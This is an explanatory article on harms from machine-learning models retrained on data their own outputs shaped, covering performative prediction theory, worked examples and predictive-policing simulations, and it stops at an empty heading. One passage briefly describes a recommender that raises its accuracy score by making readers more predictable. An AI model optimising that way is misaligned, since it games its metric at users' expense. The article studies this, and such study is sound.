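# Responsibility for harms that emerge when deployed models retrain on their own effects

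## What does it mean for a model to retrain on its own effects?

A machine-learning model turns inputs into predictions using a rule that a computer derives from past examples. Organisations use such models to score loan applicants, rank videos, plan police patrols and write text. Because the examples become outdated, organisations often retrain the model on newer data after deployment, either continuously or in periodic batches. The model may have influenced some of that data. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs affect the data later used to train it or its successor.

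These feedback loops can cause harm long after the decision that led to it. A system may pass every test at launch and start doing damage months later, even though nobody has changed the code. Whether anyone is to blame, and who should have noticed, depends a good deal on how the model's effects got into its training data.

### Once round the loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the cycle with a simple case, lending. A bank collects records of past borrowers, each pairing features, such as a credit score, with whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. It trains a model on these records to estimate the probability of repayment from the features, then uses the model on new applicants. Typically, the bank lends if the estimate is above a certain threshold and refuses if it is below. The bank records whether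 the new borrowers repay or default, adds these records to the old ones, and retrains the model, which it then uses on the next applicants.

The bank wants to know an applicant's ability to repay. This is the model's target, the thing it is meant to predict or serve. The bank's files don't contain it, so the bank uses recorded repayment as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. Retraining fits the model more and more closely to the proxy, regardless of how the target has changed in the meantime.

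Retraining creates a loop only if the model's actions affect the data it is later trained on. A weather service can refit its model every night on the day's temperatures without creating a loop, because its forecasts don't change the temperatures. Pagan and colleagues make the same point about decisions. If a new case enters the training data regardless of what the system decided about it, the data set grows, but the decision hasn't shaped it.

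### How outputs get back into the data

A deployed system can shape its own training data by determining which outcomes are observed. A firm that hires by algorithm finds out how good its recruits are but never learns how good the rejected candidates would have been. Outcomes that exist only for the cases on which the system chose to act are called selective labels. Police patrols produce them too, since officers mostly record crime where they are sent. A system can also affect who uses it in the first place. Pagan and colleagues describe voice assistants that work badly for non-native speakers, who then stop using them. The maker's data come increasingly from native speakers, and the next model may serve non-native speakers even worse.

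Predictions can also change how people behave. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that forecasts a clear road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. The paper shares its name with a young field of theory about predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to forecast. A prediction can instead make the forecast outcome more likely. A bank that charges a supposedly risky borrower a higher interest rate makes default more likely, and then records the default as evidence that the borrower was risky.

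The remaining route is more literal because someone collects the model's outputs themselves as data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a photo service whose users accept automatic tags and post the pictures online. If the model tends to tag female doctors as nurses, and its developer later gathers tagged pictures from the web, the incorrect tags become training data.

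Google's translation researchers met this problem early. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) examined pairs of web documents that a mining program had gathered as examples of translation, and searched the pages for the code of automatic translation tools. Such tools accounted for 50.6% of the Tagalog-English material and 44.5% of the Hindi-English material. Their remedy was to choose between near-equal translations in a way that left a faint statistical mark, so that Google could later recognise and discard its own output.

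*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimate covers the output of all models together. It gives an idea of how much of this text developers could collect, but how much any one developer trains on depends on its filtering.

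In practice, these routes occur together. Pagan and colleagues, who study decisions about individuals, distinguish five loops by which part of the process a decision affects, and note that a single lending system can contain all five. Its decisions can affect who applies, how creditworthy borrowers really are, what their credit scores show, whether they repay, and which of them appear in the training data.

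### From bank runs to software

The idea is much older than the software. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described and so invalidate itself. The better-known version is a parable in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, in which a sound bank fails because a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He added that such a prophecy "perpetuates a reign of error", because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right all along. In a footnote he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prediction fails. The traffic forecast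 is an example of this second kind.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightened the definition in a way that helps with machines. First, the belief must bring about the fact, so that a different belief would have brought about a different fact. Second, at least some of the people involved must get the causal order wrong and think the belief only reflected what was already true. For example, a teacher who expects a pupil to do well teaches that pupil better, and afterwards both credit the pupil's talent.

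Ordinary retraining meets this second condition automatically, because the standard mathematics of machine learning assumes that a model doesn't affect the source of its data. A default that the bank's own interest rate helped to cause is therefore treated as independent evidence about the borrower. The first condition is stricter, and some feedback loops fail it. The borrower pushed into default meets it, because the default really happened. But if police record more offences in a district because more officers are watching it, the true crime rate may not have changed, and tagging a doctor as a nurse doesn't change the doctor's job. In these cases the loop distorts the record without changing what it describes, at least until somebody acts on the record.

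Engineers treated the problem as one of maintenance. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) lists feedback loops among the costs that deployed machine-learning systems build up for their owners. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it will later be trained on. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one program might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews, and a change to either alters what users click on in both. The two systems may also belong to different companies, as when rival investment firms each run a model that trades on prices affected by the other's trades.

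For direct loops, Sculley and colleagues suggested adding some randomness to the system's choices or isolating part of the data from the model. The first is a form of exploration, which means sometimes acting against the model's current advice to learn what would happen. The second creates a holdout group of people or places that the model does not influence, which its owner can use as a comparison to measure the model's effect. They regarded hidden loops as the harder case, which makes sense because each company has the logs for only its own half of the loop.

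### What drifts, and why

Practitioners use "drift" for many kinds of gradual change, so the word is of little use until one knows what is changing. Sometimes it is the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In the first, a triage model alters which patients arrive and when. The mix of patients changes but the medical link between symptoms and illness does not, which statisticians call covariate shift. In the second, a model predicts which discharged patients will soon be readmitted. Staff follow up the high-risk patients, and some of them stay well. This changes the link between a patient's features and the outcome, which is called concept shift.

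The model's behaviour may also drift, so that after retraining the bank refuses an applicant it would have accepted in January with the same application. The target may drift too, as when a news recommender meant to serve a reader's interests changes those interests over months. Drift in the data is weak evidence of drift in the target, because the time a reader spends on a topic depends on what the recommender shows and can rise while the reader's interests stay the same.

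*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift only for a change in a model's input data that the model's own behaviour caused. It also describes a change the model did not cause, in which a crash-prediction system trained on summer data encounters snowy roads for the first time. A hospital will usually have both kinds of change at once, since its local population ages while the triage model redirects arrivals, and the admissions register shows only that the patients are different from last year's. Responsibility depends on whether the model caused the change, which the data alone can rarely establish.

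Self-caused drift is often harmless, and sometimes it is the intended result. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash never happens, so the system's success changes its own data. Pagan and colleagues found a milder benefit in a simulated recommender that initially underestimated one group's interest in a video systematically. As the users' clicks came in, this bias shrank.

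Krueger and colleagues separate good shifts from bad ones by asking whether the change is aligned with the goal, meaning whether what the system does fits what people wanted it to do. The collision warning causes a good shift because everyone wanted it to reduce crashes. A news recommender that raises its accuracy by making its readers more predictable improves its score in a way that harms them, and some training methods reward such changes without the designer intending it.

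Retraining needs care even when a model's effects are welcome. If the maker of the collision warning trains a new version on records of near-misses that omit the warnings, the new version may rate dangerous approaches as safe because no crash followed. The hospital runs the same risk with its readmission model if its files omit which patients received a follow-up visit.

### Why a test before release cannot settle it

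Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, testing data are used to confirm a system's expected performance before it goes on the market. These data necessarily come from before the system was operating, so even a rigorous and honest test can miss harm that consists in how the world, or the record of it, changes afterwards. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the broader point that we generally cannot determine from current data how a different model would perform once deployed.

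Another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations shows that a check at launch may miss an imbalance that develops later. The simulated platform starts with 496 users from one group and 504 from another, so an inspector would find almost no under-representation. The second group is, on average, less interested in the one video on offer. Users stay if the system recommends the video to them and leave if it doesn't. A newcomer replaces each user who leaves, and the larger a group's share of the platform, the more likely the newcomer is to belong to it. After 10,000 steps, the second group has 89 members.

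Developers can use simulations like this one to predict a loop's effects. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, contrasts them with offline tests, which can find bias in a fixed data set but miss its amplification over time. But a simulation depends on assumptions about how people will respond. The collapse from 504 to 89 rests partly on the assumption that newcomers resemble existing users, and a developer who assumed otherwise could get a different result. Waiting to observe the effects is not a complete solution either. Sculley and colleagues warn that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when an organisation updates its model infrequently. And if the later test data come from the system's own decisions, the loop has affected those data as well as the model.

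Much of the checking therefore has to happen after release, through monitoring and audits. Monitoring is the routine watching of a live system. An audit is a systematic examination against a stated standard, preferably by people who did not build the system. Neither has established methods yet. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, drew on workshops with practitioners, who repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor.

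Who should do the checking depends partly on roles. Under the AI Act, a provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a police force or a bank. A bank that commissions a credit model and runs it under its own name is both. If the bank instead uses a model from a separate provider, the provider may know exactly how the model retrains but never have seen the loan files it retrains on, while the bank holds the files but may not know that the model is still changing.

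## Where does repeated retraining lead?

If a model helped to produce the data on which its owner retrains it, the new version will change those data again, and the owner will soon have reason to retrain once more. This process doesn't always settle, but *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) gives conditions under which it does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed the field in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*.

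### Data that depend on the model

Textbook machine learning assumes a fixed distribution, in which each combination of features and outcomes always occurs with the same frequency. Perdomo and colleagues replaced this fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys the model with those parameters. A strict lending model and a lenient one would lead to different interest rates and default rates in the same town, so each has its own D(θ).

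A loss measures how wrong a prediction is in a single case, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that deploying it produces. This is harder to minimise than an ordinary average loss, because changing the model's parameters θ changes both the predictions and the data used to score them.

The paper idealises retraining as repeated risk minimisation, in which the owner deploys a model, waits for D(θ) to appear, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys that one, and repeats the process. A stable point is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged because it is already the best fit to the data it brings about. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk, and a model can be either one without being the other.

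Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. The owner only has to retrain the model and see whether it changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), points out that confirming an optimum would require knowing how every other possible model would do on the data that model would cause.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a video platform uses a single number, θ, to predict how many minutes a day its users will watch. The higher the prediction, the harder the platform promotes its videos. Users then watch 10 + 0.5θ minutes a day on average. Their viewing times also become more alike as θ rises, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 100 − θ.

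Under squared loss, the best single prediction is the average outcome. Without any promotion, users watch 10 minutes on average, so the first model predicts 10. Once the platform acts on that prediction, the average rises to 15, and the next model predicts 15. The average then rises to 17.5, and both continue towards 20, where the prediction and the average are equal and retraining no longer changes the prediction.

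The performative risk is the variance plus the squared gap between the average outcome and the prediction, or 100 − θ + (10 − 0.5θ)².

| Prediction θ | Average minutes watched | Variance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 90 | 115 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 85 | 91.25 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 82.5 | 84.06 |
| 20 (stable point) | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 22 (performative optimum) | 21 | 78 | 79 |

The lowest risk is at 22, where the prediction is one minute too high. That error adds 1 to the risk, but the extra promotion makes users more uniform, which reduces the variance by 2. Ordinary retraining starting from 22 would give 21, then 20.5, and move back toward 20.

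### When retraining settles

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on one property of the world and two of the loss.

Sensitivity, ε, is the most the data distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The paper measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must shift to turn one distribution into the other. On the video platform, ε is about 0.5, because each extra predicted minute adds half a minute of watching.

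Strong convexity requires the loss, plotted against the parameters, to form a bowl with an upward curvature of at least γ everywhere. Such a bowl has a single lowest point, and the more sharply it curves, the less that point moves when the data shift a little. Smoothness requires the bowl's slope to change at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change. This rules out kinks and limits how far a small shift in the data can move the model.

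If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. Suppose two models are a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βεd. If the losses have curvature γ, their minima are then at most βεd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ, which is below one when ε is below γ/β, so the models move closer every round.

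For squared loss with a single number to predict, γ and β are equal and the threshold is 1, so the platform, at about 0.5, is well below it. Each retraining halves the platform's distance from 20 minutes, and seven retrainings reduce that distance from 10 minutes to less than a tenth of a minute. With a response of 0.9, the same reduction would take 44 retrainings, or nearly four years at one a month. A loop close to the threshold also magnifies errors. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) studies several retraining systems that influence one another, but its result on retraining errors also applies to a single system. If each retraining misses its best fit by up to one minute, the model ends up within 2 minutes of the stable point when the response is 0.5, but only within 10 minutes when it is 0.9.

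If users instead watch 10 + 1.2θ minutes, the predictions go from 10 to 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4, 99.3 and, after the sixth retraining, 129. (The variance has to follow some other formula here, since 100 − θ would become negative, but it doesn't affect the retraining.) Each model fits its training data perfectly, but the error after deployment grows each time, from 12 minutes to 14.4 and then 17.3. A stable point exists mathematically, at −50 minutes, but retraining moves the predictions away from it. If the response is exactly 1, there is no stable point and the prediction rises by 10 minutes with each retraining.

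Perdomo and colleagues used an example of this same form to show that no looser threshold would work in general. They also showed that retraining can fail if either condition on the loss is missing. If the loss is a straight line rather than a bowl-shaped curve, the model can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly it influences the data.

A system that crosses the threshold may still settle, but it is no longer guaranteed to. "Performative Prediction" also reports a simulation of a lender using 18,357 real credit records, in which applicants adjusted three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. Changing the model by one small step per round also converged when responses were weak, even though none of the tested settings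 met the theoretical condition for that method.

### A settled loop can still do harm

A runaway loop tends to be noticed because its errors grow, but a stable loop can appear to work very well. On the video platform, users who once watched 10 minutes a day now watch 20, and the platform caused the whole increase. Yet the prediction is right on average, and the measured error fell at every retraining, from 115 to 80, so a manager who saw only the error would conclude that the system was improving. The error doesn't measure whether the extra ten minutes are good for the users, since watching time is only a proxy for their interests.

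Fybish and Susnjak describe a more serious case, a hospital model that predicts which patients will die. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will look correct in the hospital's records. Such a model could be stable and accurate while causing deaths, and retraining would give the hospital no reason to revise it. An organisation therefore can't answer a complaint of harm by showing that its model has stopped changing and predicts well.

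The performative optimum raises a different problem, because it can achieve a lower error by changing people. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the optimum and the stable point with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Their formulas can be applied to a hypothetical course that 60% of one group of students and 40% of another would pass if nobody made predictions. In this example, raising a predicted pass rate by ten percentage points raises the actual rate by two, and lowering it has the opposite effect. The stable model predicts 62.5% and 37.5%, and the actual rates match. The optimal model predicts 66.7% and 33.3%, but the actual rates are 63.3% and 36.7%. It still has the lower average squared error, because pushing the groups further apart makes each student's result slightly more certain. That lower error comes partly from more students in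 the weaker group failing.

Some common practices might select for this kind of advantage, although ordinary retraining doesn't. A company that releases several versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest live error would choose 22 over 20 on the video platform, even if nobody intended to influence users. How much it could gain depends on how far its predictions can steer people, which researchers call its performative power.

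Models are sometimes meant to change what they predict, as when a hospital predicts readmissions in order to prevent them. Fybish and Susnjak report a dispute between those who see performative effects as potentially good and those who want modellers to counteract them. Khosrowi, whose work they summarise, finds both positions unsatisfactory, because the first may let values shape models in ways that damage their credibility and the second may give up real benefits. The theory measures success only by the loss, so it cannot settle this dispute.

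### Strong feedback

The original theorem covers only models with a limited influence on their data. Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that this influence is often large in real settings. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of two parts. One part doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and the other is the model's prediction times a fixed multiplier. The video platform has this form, with 10 as the independent part and 0.5 as the multiplier, so its stable point is 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20. Plain retraining converges only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1.

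A penalty on large predictions, which statisticians call regularisation, can keep retraining stable when feedback is stronger. In the runaway example, a penalty equal to the square of the prediction halves the update from 10 + 1.2θ to 5 + 0.6θ, and the predictions settle at 12.5. Users then watch 25 minutes on average, so the model is stable but predicts only half the actual watch time. Hardt accepts this error because he is interested in rankings, and the best video still comes first if all predictions are too low by the same factor. He says that suitably controlled retraining would eventually rank by quality even if clicks depended 90% on a platform's own ranking and 10% on the quality of the item.

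This requires the feedback to be equally strong everywhere. Hardt also gives the formula for feedback that varies, and a worrying case is easy to construct from it. One video might have an independent appeal of 10 and a multiple of 0.5, and another an appeal of 6 and a multiple of 0.8 because its viewers are easier to influence. Their stable predictions are 20 and 30, so the less appealing video ranks higher. The penalty used above would put the more appealing video first again, at 6.7 against 5, but a platform that profits from watching time has little reason to apply it.

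The most useful result for questions of responsibility is that an owner can use three successive models to work out where the loop is heading. On the video platform, the prediction rose by 5 and then by 2.5. Dividing the second change by the first gives the feedback strength, 0.5, from which the owner can calculate the eventual prediction of 20. In the runaway case, the changes are 12 and 14.4, and their ratio of 1.2 is a warning after only two retrainings. An owner who kept its old models and could have done this calculation would find it hard to call the outcome unforeseeable. But the calculation assumes that nothing else is changing. If users' tastes also shift for other reasons between retrainings, the ratio reflects both those shifts and the feedback.

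### Cut-offs and loops that never settle

Many organisations act on predictions by applying a cut-off, which breaks the sensitivity condition. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils' likelihood of graduating jumps at the cut-off that schools use to decide who gets extra help. Two models that differ only slightly may put a pupil on opposite sides of the cut-off and lead to very different outcomes, so no fixed ε can bound the response.

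Their simplest example has no stable point. Applied to a school, it describes pupils who get help if their predicted chance of graduating is at most one half, and who always graduate with help and never without it. When the model predicts failure, the pupil gets help and graduates. The retrained model then predicts success, so the help stops and the next pupil fails. With each retraining, the predicted chance switches between 0 and 1, forever, even though each retrained model perfectly fits the data produced under the previous one.

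Farina and Perdomo note a difficulty besides cut-offs. The two most common losses in machine learning, squared loss and log loss, fail the strong convexity condition once the model uses features, unless the developer adds a penalty. Even where a stable point exists, it may be infeasible to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that, under standard assumptions, finding even an approximate one can become computationally intractable just beyond the threshold that Perdomo and colleagues identified.

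Farina and Perdomo get around these obstacles by allowing the owner to choose at random among its past models. They prove that for many standard training methods, this mixture becomes stable on average, meaning no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. They assume nothing about how people respond. In the school example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round brings the predictions close to one half. The predictions no longer swing between extremes, but this stability falls well short of a good policy for pupils. A prediction of one half is useless to a teacher, and whether a pupil gets help now depends on which side of the cut-off that round's prediction happens to fall.

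### Changing people makes it harder to learn about them

The results so far assume that the model's owner has unlimited data. In practice, an organisation often tries a system on a sample before extending it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model trained on such a sample will work on the wider population when the sample, the population or both react to its predictions. They derive generalisation bounds, which are limits that hold with a stated probability on how much worse the model can do than it did on the sample, or than the best available model.

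One part of the paper's bound reflects ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. If that share stays the same, collecting more data doesn't remove this part. This part also grows with the number of retrainings, and it grows exponentially when people and the model respond strongly enough to each other. The paper describes this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

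German employment records illustrate the bound. An employment agency might predict who will remain out of work and offer those people training, which would make the predictions less accurate if the training succeeded. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, had at least one changed entry in their data 14 days later. With 95% probability, the bound limits the gap between the model's error in the population and its error on the sample to about 0.3. Always predicting a 50% chance gives an error of 0.69, so a gap of 0.3 is large. Sampling error contributed only 0.01 of the bound, and the changed records accounted for the rest.

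This was a calculation of what could go wrong, and the actual error may have been much smaller. Rodemann and colleagues had no records of past predictions, so they couldn't tell how many of the changes a prediction would have caused. In a second exercise, they simulated training for between 1% and 50% of another group, assuming that it always led to a job. The guarantee became weaker as more people received the training. An agency whose training works should therefore trust its model's accuracy less, though this is hardly an argument for helping fewer people.

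In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts, but the wider population reacts against the predictions. In the paper's hypothetical example, drivers in San Francisco follow a routing app faithfully during a trial, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite after its release. The trial would look like a success because its participants had made the forecasts come true. A pilot study is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, unless its organisers have reason to think other people will react in the same way.

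Rodemann and colleagues conclude that, to get the strongest guarantee, an organisation should release the first model, from before anyone reacted, and use the later data only to estimate how strongly people respond. This protects against a population whose reactions nobody has yet seen, but the model with the best guarantee need not have the lowest error. On the video platform, where everyone reacts in the same known way, the recommendation would be poor advice, since the first model has an error of 115 and the stable one 80.

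### What nobody has measured

Knowing a real system's distribution map would help in applying any of these results to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues found no study that had recorded one by deploying a series of models and collecting the data that followed each. Doing so would be expensive and in some settings unethical, and the map would cover only the models deployed. Experiments in this area mostly use invented data, or real data with an invented reaction added, as in the credit simulation. An organisation can learn from the theory what to look for, but there is little evidence on how many deployed systems lie below the threshold.

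The standard theory also assumes that people finish reacting to one model before the next arrives. Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast road traffic, which may adjust to new route recommendations within hours, with lending, where applicants may need years to learn how a model treats them. Later versions of the theory allow for gradual reactions by making the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model. A bank that retrains every quarter may never observe the full effect of any of its models, because it replaces each one before borrowers have finished reacting.

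## What happened when police patrols were planned from police data?

Police records contain only the crime that residents reported or officers came across, so patrols planned from those records can also shape them. Researchers have studied this loop mainly through one American product, PredPol, and mainly by simulation, although PredPol's developers also ran a trial with real patrols in Los Angeles.

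### How PredPol forecast crime

PredPol's method comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the version that the Los Angeles police tested. It divides a district into boxes 150 metres square and estimates the rate of incidents in each box at time t as

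λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

The background rate μ reflects how many incidents the box has had over the past year. The sum covers earlier incidents in the box, which happened at times tᵢ. Each one initially raises the rate by θω, and the increase fades at rate ω, so one incident leads directly to θ others on average. Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. In a box that normally has one burglary every hundred days, a new burglary triples the expected rate from 0.01 to 0.03 a day, and half of the increase is gone after a week.

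At four every morning, the software re-estimated these numbers from the previous 365 days of crime reports, and officers received a map of the twenty highest-ranked boxes. The formula has no term for where the police had been, so it doesn't account for crimes that a patrol prevented or incidents that officers recorded only because they were there. Despite the daily retraining, 97% of the boxes in one Los Angeles division reappeared the next day, and 62% were still on the map after thirty days.

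### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied this algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics. By this estimate, the rate of drug use varied little across Oakland, but the police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

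Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate. The algorithm reproduced an imbalance that was already in the police records, so this much-cited result doesn't involve a feedback loop.

A second simulation tested the feedback loop by adding 20% to the recorded incidents wherever the algorithm sent patrols and including the extra incidents in later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas exceeded the rate elsewhere by a growing margin. The 20% was an assumption, and no Oakland patrol ever followed these forecasts. Motherboard reported that the city's police had turned down predictive policing.

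PredPol's defenders objected that the company didn't forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that she and Isaac chose drug crime because a health survey offered an independent comparison. Another complaint was that the estimate placed drug use at people's homes, though people don't always take drugs there. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that the second simulation would work the same way even if the estimate were wrong.

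### Patrols drawn from an urn

A simulation can show that a feedback loop occurs but not always why. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduced the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded incidents in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area it stands for. The probability of finding a crime there equals the area's crime rate. If the officer finds one, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. An area's share of the balls is therefore both its share of the records and its chance of getting the next patrol.

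If both areas have the same crime rate, each should get half the patrols. Instead, the long-run split is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. Starting with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Starting with nine red and one black, area A gets 90% of patrols on average. A long history makes the split less random but no more accurate. Oakland's two busiest areas had 609 and 379 past incidents in the data that Ensign and colleagues used. Even if the true rates were identical, the first area would keep close to 62% of patrols indefinitely.

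Unequal rates lead to a more extreme result. If a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B. The small difference compounds because each crime found in an area brings more visits to it.

How long this takes depends on how many past records the police use. If they planned each round of patrols only from the previous round's finds, B's lead would grow by a factor of 1.1 each time, and B would have over 90% of patrols after 24 rounds. If they kept every record forever, the urn would on average need more than ten billion times its original number of balls to reach the same point, so a city that keeps its records for a long time might never approach the limit the theorem describes. PredPol uses a one-year window, which puts it between these two cases. Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball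 had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for the two Oakland areas. Over 1,000 days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, which should have received 56.7%.

### What residents' reports change

Police also hear about crime from the public, and these reports arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues therefore gave incidents that officers discover a weight w and incidents that residents report a weight 1 − w. They assumed that both kinds follow the true crime rate. Area A's long-run share of patrols is then

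x = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ),

where λ* is A's true share of crime and κ compares the total weight of the reports with the weighted difference in discovered crime between the areas. With rates of 10% and 11%, λ* is 10/21, or 47.6%, and κ is 21(1 − w)/w. If the two kinds of incident have equal weight, κ is 21 and x is 11 − √(121 − 10), or 0.464.

| Weight of discovered incidents | κ | Area A's share of patrols |
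|---|---|---|
| 0 (true share) | – | 47.6% |
| 0.5 | 21 | 46.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.33 | 37.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

Residents' reports therefore greatly weaken the feedback loop, and the collapse to zero happens only when almost all the data come from patrols. The error is larger when the areas' crime rates differ more. With rates of 10% and 20% and equal weights, the first area gets 26.8% of patrols instead of 33.3%. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is a problem for predictive policing, because forecasts are most useful when crime rates differ.

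The equation also helps explain why the two sides often didn't address each other's arguments. The value of w is high for drug possession, which police mostly find by looking for it, and low for burglaries and stolen cars, which victims usually report themselves.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues proposed filtering the forecasting software's input without changing the software itself. Between two areas, the police keep each incident that officers discover with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. Suppose A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, B gets 100, and both have a crime rate of 10%. Officers record 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The filter keeps a tenth of A's incidents and nine tenths of B's, which leaves nine from each. If B's rate were 11%, the filter would keep an average of 9 incidents from A and 9.9 from B, which matches the ratio of their crime rates.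 Survey statisticians make a similar adjustment when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Residents' reports don't need this filter, but they must count in full even for an area that no officer visited that day.

In 300 year-long simulations of PredPol on the Oakland data, the unfiltered forecasts varied greatly between runs and didn't settle at the right split. With the filter, they fluctuated considerably around that split.

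The remedy depends on conditions that a police force may not meet. Its records must distinguish discovered incidents from reported ones, and it must know where its patrols went. It must also keep sending some patrols to both areas, because no filter can recover incidents that nobody saw. The model treats the crime rate as fixed, although patrols are meant to lower it. Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy might fail if discovered and reported incidents don't follow the true crime rate.

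There is good reason to doubt that victims' reports accurately show where crime occurs. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, built a simulation from survey data on victims in Bogotá, where willingness to report a crime differs between districts. Predicted hotspots shifted from high-crime districts with low reporting to districts whose residents reported more. If victims report 60% of burglaries in one district and 30% in another with the same burglary rate, the first appears to have twice the burglary rate, and filtering patrol data won't correct this. The distortion comes from differences in residents' reporting and needs no feedback loop, but it leaves the under-reporting district with too little protection.

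### Compared with what?

Police departments planned patrols from crime maps long before they bought forecasting software, so the practical alternative to PredPol is to use those maps, which may also create a feedback loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, using crime records from Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. They simulated 300 days of patrols under eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any incidents. Each day's forecast used the incidents that simulated officers had detected, plus any that residents had reported.

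PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods. But its patrols became less evenly distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight settings. Patrols based on a conventional map of the past month's crimes did so in six, and those based on a map with a longer history did so in three. A department that compared the systems over a few weeks might therefore choose the one whose patrols become uneven fastest.

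The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. When PredPol used records of aggravated assault, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used records of all types of crime, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, which many readers of the Oakland study would not expect. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that they treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and ignored deterrence. The study is more useful as evidence that different systems produce different feedback loops than as a forecast for Baltimore.

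### The trial in Los Angeles

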